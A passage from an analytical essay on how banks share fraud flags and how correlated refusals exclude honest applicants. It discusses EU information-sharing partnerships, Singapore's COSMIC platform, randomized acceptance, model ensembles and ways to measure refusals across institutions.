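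A fraudster needs to get past only one of the five banks, so the share of all fraudsters who get in somewhere depends on how well each check detects them. If each check stops 80% of the flagged fraudsters, that share is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 71%. If each check stops 98%, it is 19%.

In practice the checks are unlikely to be independent, because five analysts who read the same marker and the same bank statement will often agree, whether they are right or wrong. In the table, r is again the share of cases in which all five banks in effect rely on one judgment.

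| What the banks do with the flag | Honest people whom all five refuse, per million | Fraudsters who get in, if each check stops 80% | Fraudsters who get in, if each check stops 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone flagged | 20,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Reread the same evidence and always agree (r = 1) | 2,000 | 28% | 12% |
| Run partly separate checks (r = 0.3) | 600 | 58% | 17% |
| Run fully separate checks (r = 0) | 0.2 | 71% | 19% |

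Rereading the same evidence removes 90% of the exclusion without giving fraudsters five new chances to pass. It still leaves 2,000 people per million without an account, which is a lot. Banks can reduce that number mainly by looking for new evidence, such as the care worker's message from the former flatmate. But if all five banks ask for the same document and the customer has lost it, as Ms D had lost her messages with the broker, all five checks will fail.

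Among a million applicants, the good check lets nearly all of the 19,800 wrongly flagged people open an account somewhere, but it also lets in an additional 865 fraudsters, or one for about every 23 honest people. The poor check lets in an additional 6,051 fraudsters, or one for about every three honest people.

A bank may not want to run even a fairly good check. The earlier figures put an honest customer's business at $300 and the expected loss from a criminal at $10,000. With those figures, a check that wrongly refuses 10% of honest people pays for itself only if it stops more than 94% of the flagged fraudsters, even before staff costs. If it stops 98%, the bank could spend up to about $123 on checking each flagged applicant. The bank does better to refuse them all if the check stops only 80%. A duty to check will therefore probably need enforcement, because the people who benefit most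 are applicants the bank would rather turn away.

### What a shared flag should contain

A second bank can check a flag properly only if it knows the evidence behind it. A marker for "misuse of facility" gives only the first bank's conclusion. If the record also shows that £900 arrived in a care worker's account from an unfamiliar sender and that most of it left the same evening, the second bank can ask the care worker a useful question. But sharing evidence reduces privacy more than sharing a marker alone. Other companies learn about the care worker's rent and perhaps a flatmate's name, and more employees learn which patterns make banks suspicious.

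The flag should also include the institution that made it, the date, the type of proof and any earlier flags it was based on. Several refusals are strong evidence of fraud only if they come from separate judgments, and a bank can't tell whether they do unless each entry includes its source.

A further rule would bar institutions from filing a flag that rests only on other institutions' flags. Santander's marker against Mr G is the kind of record it would prevent. In the earlier cascade model, one mistake produces five records on average if a person makes eight applications after each new record. If the rule cut the share of refusals that leave another record from one in five to one in 50, the average would fall to about 1.1. Little information would be lost. A real fraudster whom six banks refused because of one marker would have one marker instead of seven, but the other six would have contained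 no new evidence.

A bank can easily evade this rule, though, because it can nearly always find some small reason of its own to file, such as a recent change of address. A stricter version would require the filing bank's own evidence to meet the standard for a marker without counting the earlier flags.

### The European Union's information-sharing partnerships

The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation turns several of these ideas into law. It lets banks and other companies with money-laundering duties form partnerships to exchange information about customers, on these conditions:

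- A member can't rely solely on what it receives from the partnership.
- It has to assess the information before using it in a decision that affects the customer.
- If the information contributes to a refusal or closure, the member's records must show that it came from a partnership.
- Members must log every exchange, and with a few exceptions, such as reports to the authorities, they can't pass on what they receive.
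- They can share the output of AI systems only if people have adequately overseen the process.
- They can share suspicions from a suspicious transaction report, the European equivalent of a SAR, only if the authority that received it agrees.

The regulation also requires companies that use data on crimes to distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. When a company uses an automated system to refuse a customer, a person has to be meaningfully involved. The customer can get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious transaction report. Companies can't use the data for commercial purposes, which should keep it out of marketing and ordinary credit scores.

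How well this protects honest people depends on what counts as assessing the information. If an analyst only has to read the other bank's file and agree with it, the result will be close to the r = 1 row in the table. The regulation also requires members to assess customers' transactions themselves. That works for an existing customer, whose payments the bank can see. But an applicant has no payments at the second bank yet, so that bank could only reread the first bank's evidence or ask the applicant.

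The rule against passing information on may also have a gap. Members can share their own analysis of a customer's risk, and that analysis could rest largely on something another member told them. The refusing bank has to note the information's origin in its own records, but the article on partnerships does not expressly require the bank to include that note when it shares the analysis. Members can exchange information about high-risk customers and about anyone on whom they need more information to decide whether the risk is high. That second group could include nearly everyone who sets off an alert.

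The partnership rules apply from 10 July 2027, so there are no results yet. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data-protection authorities, is writing guidelines on the rules with the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority and plans a public consultation in the first half of 2027. The guidelines could close much of the gap by stating that an assessment needs at least one piece of evidence from outside the partnership. Supervisors must verify each partnership's safeguards before it begins and can later demand an independent audit.

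### Singapore's COSMIC platform

Singapore already has a working scheme with similar limits, a platform called COSMIC. Banks use it to warn each other about customers who may be laundering money, financing terrorism or helping to finance weapons of mass destruction. The central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched it in April 2024 with six large banks. It covers commercial banking, particularly shell companies, trade finance and weapons proliferation.

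According to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Explanatory Brief for Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill 2023* (2023), banks can share information only if a customer shows several warning signs, set in advance, that together pass a threshold. This keeps many mistaken suspicions from being shared. For example, if two warning signs each appear in 2% of honest customers and 90% of criminals, and occur independently within each group, both appear in only 0.04% of honest customers but 81% of criminals.

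A bank can use the platform to ask another bank about a customer, send it a warning, or put the customer on a watchlist that all members see. In the original design, as described by the Singapore law firm Allen & Gledhill (2021), a warning had to explain the context and the warning signs, and the bank that received it had to assess its own customer. A bank was to put a customer on the watchlist only if the customer had passed a higher threshold and the bank had already reported the customer to the authorities and decided to end the relationship. The most widely visible flag therefore needed the most evidence, whereas a Cifas marker is visible to all members from the start.

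The draft rules added further protections, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Seeks Feedback on Requirements on FI-FI Information Sharing under COSMIC* (2023):

- Before dropping or refusing a customer, a bank has to consider other available information, such as its own investigations.
- Before putting a customer on the watchlist, it has to raise its concerns with them, unless this is impracticable.
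- It must promptly remove a mistaken entry, or one that no longer meets the threshold.
- It must correct errors in what it has shared, especially when the customer has cleared up an earlier concern.

MAS also planned to treat the platform's watchlist less strictly than official lists, so that another bank's suspicion would not count as much as a government decision. The final rules took effect with the launch, and MAS issued guidelines on them that October, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Guidelines Issued to Provide Guidance on Requirements for FIs to Share* (2024). Banks that ignore the guidelines risk a worse supervisory assessment. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* confirms that the safeguards include not relying solely on COSMIC information and letting customers explain their behaviour.

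ASIFMA (2021), an association of financial firms in Asia, told MAS that its members were worried about having to let customers explain. A bank's questions could tip off a launderer, so the bank has to ask about the transactions without revealing the warning signs, which are confidential by law. The law also protects banks from civil claims over what they share, provided they act in good faith, with reasonable care and within the thresholds. This encourages them to share, but a customer harmed by an honest mistake may have nobody to sue.

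The published results are encouraging but vague. Fintech News Singapore reports that the shared information led banks to file additional suspicious transaction reports, and that banks closed a "significant number" of suspicious accounts after reviews and investigations. The number of closures alone can't show whether the safeguards work. It would be more useful to know how often a customer's explanation changed a bank's decision, and how many watchlist entries banks later removed as mistakes.

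Those figures will matter more as COSMIC grows. MAS will extend it to more large banks and other kinds of financial crime over the next two years, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). MAS has also said it plans to make some sharing compulsory, which might push banks to share doubtful cases, as Cifas's filing duty may do. COSMIC's record so far also comes mostly from companies, which usually have invoices and contracts to show, while a care worker explaining a £900 payment may have only a text message.

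### Expiry, corrections and a guaranteed account

Expiry dates limit the harm from mistakes that nobody finds. If Cifas halved its six-year maximum and members kept filing 106,000 misuse markers a year, the database would eventually hold about 318,000 of them instead of 636,000, and a mistaken marker would do harm for half as long. But earlier expiry would also delete records that may still be informative, as the bankruptcy flags in the American study were. A compromise would be to let a marker older than, say, two years trigger a check but never be a reason for refusal.

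How long a suspicion stays on file depends on when the retention period starts as well as how long it lasts. EU companies have to keep customer records for five years after a relationship ends or after they refuse an applicant, and then delete them unless an authority or another law requires longer. If a bank refuses someone in the fourth year because of another bank's old suspicion, it starts its own five-year period, so the suspicion can stay on file somewhere for nine years. Counting every later period from the original event would prevent this, but banks would need to know the source of each flag.

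Errors are easiest to correct when there is only one copy of a record. If members look up a central database each time and keep nothing, deleting the record once corrects it for everybody. But banks keep copies, partly because the law requires them to. The EU regulation makes members of a partnership retain what they receive, unredacted, so a mistaken accusation will probably stay in their files with a correction attached. The compulsory log of exchanges at least makes it possible to identify who needs the correction. A stronger rule would also require banks that refused someone because of the record to write to that person and invite a new application. This would take one letter per refusal and would reach people who have given up applying.

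A guaranteed basic account limits exclusion, whatever its cause. Britain's basic accounts do not do this for flagged people, because banks can refuse them on financial crime grounds. Suppose instead that one provider had to accept all 28,800 flagged applicants from the example, but restricted their accounts. Customers could receive wages and pay rent, but the provider would hold money from unfamiliar senders for a few days. If the restrictions cut the expected loss from each fraudster from $10,000 to $500, the 9,000 fraudsters would cost $4.5 million. That is about $227 for each honest person who got an account, compared with the $3,000 lost by the wrongly refused customer in the earlier example.

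The $500 is a guess, and criminals would look for ways around the restrictions. One provider should not bear the whole cost, since the other banks benefit from sending their flagged applicants elsewhere. The account wouldn't directly get anyone a mortgage or a phone contract, but a year of normal use would give other institutions some evidence in the customer's favour.

### Accepting some people at random

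The remaining remedies change the models, so they can't do much about a mistaken marker. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for deciding some cases by lottery. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that when two people have nearly equal claims to something only one can have, the person with the weaker claim should still get a chance. They add that a model's scores are uncertain, so a strict cutoff lets tiny and possibly meaningless differences decide who is rejected. When many institutions use similar scores, they all reject the people just below the cutoff.

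One version works like this when there are places for a quarter of the applicants:

1. The top 12.5% get a place automatically.
2. The next 25%, who are the people on either side of the usual cutoff, enter a lottery for the other half of the places.
3. People with higher scores have a better chance in the lottery.

In simulations with more than two decision-makers, a lottery cut the share of people refused by all of them by more than 20%, while making the people selected about 2% less suitable on average.

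Jain and colleagues also tested lotteries on Swiss records of unemployed people, aiming to pick those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 models on different halves of the data. Anyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter got a place, and the others had a chance that depended on how many models put them there. With one type of model, 64.1% of the people selected stayed unemployed for a year, compared with 64.3% without any lottery and 63.7% with a lottery of the same size among people near the cutoff. Randomising where the models disagreed therefore barely reduced accuracy, though the models were not very accurate to begin with.

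For fraud screening, suppose half of the 19,800 wrongly flagged people are close to the threshold, but only 900 of the 9,000 flagged fraudsters are. If each of the five banks accepts a random 20% of these borderline people, about 6,660 honest people and 605 fraudsters would get into at least one bank, or 11 honest people for each fraudster. The shares near the threshold are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

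If the vendor draws once for all its clients, the five banks still refuse the same people. If a bank draws again each time someone reapplies, fraudsters will keep reapplying. Each bank should therefore make its own draw once for each applicant and keep the result. A fraudster who tries 20 banks under these rules is still almost certain to be accepted by at least one.

Jain and colleagues don't recommend lotteries everywhere. Criminal courts, for instance, have to judge each defendant on the evidence, and a fraud marker is more like a criminal accusation than a job application. It would be unfair to decide at random whom to accuse. Deciding at random which borderline applicants get a restricted account seems much easier to defend.

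Hedden and Raghavan question the moral argument because they think that when some people have stronger claims than others, fairness may require giving the good to those with the strongest. They also report that Creel objects to systemic exclusion only if a cheap alternative would reduce it instead of moving it to other people. A lottery is more likely to meet this condition for bank accounts than for a fixed number of jobs.

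### Different models and combined models

Telling banks to use different models will not help if the models refuse the same people. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain and colleagues argue that variety among models, criteria and institutions is valuable only insofar as it opens opportunities to different people. They point out that a single model with some randomness could do this too. A regulator should therefore compare which applicants each bank refuses instead of counting how many vendors supply the models.

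One simple way to get different models is to train several on the same data with different random settings. *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows when this works. A model can be wrong about someone because of chance in training, in which case another run may get it right. But if the training data contain nobody like that person, all the runs are likely to fail. For example, suppose one applicant in 10,000 is paid in an unusual but honest way. A random sample of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such applicants, and five models trained on a sample without them could all reject them while looking accurate overall. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 records. The paper proves that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

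If chance in training causes the errors, retraining can help a great deal. The paper's result concerns methods whose prediction about a person rarely changes when they get a new sample of data but keep the same random settings. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about someone, and ρ the chance that the prediction changes with the sample. For most samples, the chance that k separately trained models are all wrong is then at most

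(2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and five models, the limit is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. Methods this stable need far more data, so the paper recommends dividing the data between the models unless stability is useful for other reasons. Two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than a single model trained on all the data fails. The proof assumes that a perfect rule exists, which is doubtful for fraud. Dividing the data is also hard when there is little of it. The Chilean bank's eight confirmed impersonations would give five models fewer than two each.

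Hedden and Raghavan prefer the opposite approach of combining many models into one ensemble. In their hiring simulations, firms could only estimate the true quality of 1,000 candidates. Firms chose the best candidates when they all used the average of their estimates, did almost as well when each used its own, and did worst when they all shared one ordinary estimate. The average worked best because every decision used all the information.

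The same idea looks even better for detecting fraud. Suppose five models each flag 2% of honest people and 90% of fraudsters, and all five banks refuse anyone flagged by at least three models.

| What the five banks use | Honest people whom all five refuse, per million | Fraudsters who get in somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 20,000 | 10% |
| Five separate models, independent mistakes | 0.003 | 41% |
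| Majority vote, independent mistakes | 78 | 0.9% |
| Five separate models, partly shared mistakes (r = 0.3) | 6,000 | 32% |
| Majority vote, partly shared mistakes (r = 0.3) | 6,054 | 3.6% |

If the models' mistakes overlap to a realistic degree, the vote shuts out about as many honest people as five separate models do and lets in far fewer fraudsters. It also does better than one shared model on both counts. This is a strong argument that variety does not always require separate decisions. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical, because somebody has to pay for collecting the data and building every model. For fraud, the builder would also hold the personal data behind all five models. The vote would not help the care worker if all five models used the same marker.

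They suggest that the most serious problem with shared systems may be that they stop learning about options that did badly at first. In a simple simulation, 1,000 people take turns choosing between two options, and each picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may abandon it and never discover the mistake. This happened less often when the simulation split people into separate groups that could not see each other's results. Banks that all learn from the same records could similarly give up on a type of customer if the first few were fraudsters. An ensemble would not solve this by itself, and would also need to accept some applicants at random.

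### Measuring refusals across institutions

The hiring data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed were, by their account, the first to show real algorithmic decisions about the same applicants at several employers, and one vendor's records were enough. A financial regulator could collect the equivalent from banks every quarter:

1. Each bank lists its applicants, its decisions, and the source of each refusal (its own evidence, a marker or a vendor's score).
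2. It replaces each applicant's name and birth date with a code, calculated with a secret key that all the banks share.
3. An independent body without the key, such as a statistics office, matches the codes and counts how many banks refused each person.
4. It publishes only totals, leaves out very small groups, and deletes the matched file.

The safeguards are essential because a file of people whom every bank has refused would work as a blacklist. The matched file should never go back to the banks, which have the key and could work out who is in it. The law should also forbid using it for decisions about individuals. Changing the key every quarter would limit the damage from a leak, but it would prevent the regulator from seeing whether the same people still lack an account a year later. To track this, the regulator could keep the same key for longer on a separate sample with tighter access.

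The regulator should publish how many people were refused by one bank, by two banks and so on, as well as how many were refused by every bank they tried. In the example with five banks, if three start using the same score, the share of honest people refused by all five rises only to 8 per million, but the share refused by at least three rises from 78 per million to 20,000. With the wider count, the regulator would therefore notice the problem long before the last bank adopted the score.

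Matching a moderate number of people across banks is enough to see a trend. If 0.6% of applicants are refused everywhere, matching 100,000 people who each applied to several banks would give an estimate between about 0.55% and 0.65%. The regulator should compare the result with the independence baseline for the same banks. It should also compare refusals that cite a marker with those that cite a vendor's score, since the two kinds of refusal need different remedies.

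The count of people refused by every bank would include real fraudsters. With r = 0.3 in the running example, all five banks refuse 5,940 honest people and 6,833 fraudsters out of a million applicants. A fall in the total could therefore result from fewer mistakes or from worse fraud detection. To find out which, independent reviewers could re-examine the evidence on a random 400 of the people every bank refused, which would estimate the honest share to within about five percentage points. The reviewers would have to go through the banks, since only the banks could turn the codes back into names.

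The count would miss people who give up after one refusal, though a short survey of people with a single refusal could estimate how many gave up. It would also undercount people whose names are spelled in different ways. "Catherine" and "Katherine" produce unrelated codes, so one person refused under both spellings would look like two people with one refusal each. Standardising names before coding would reduce this problem.
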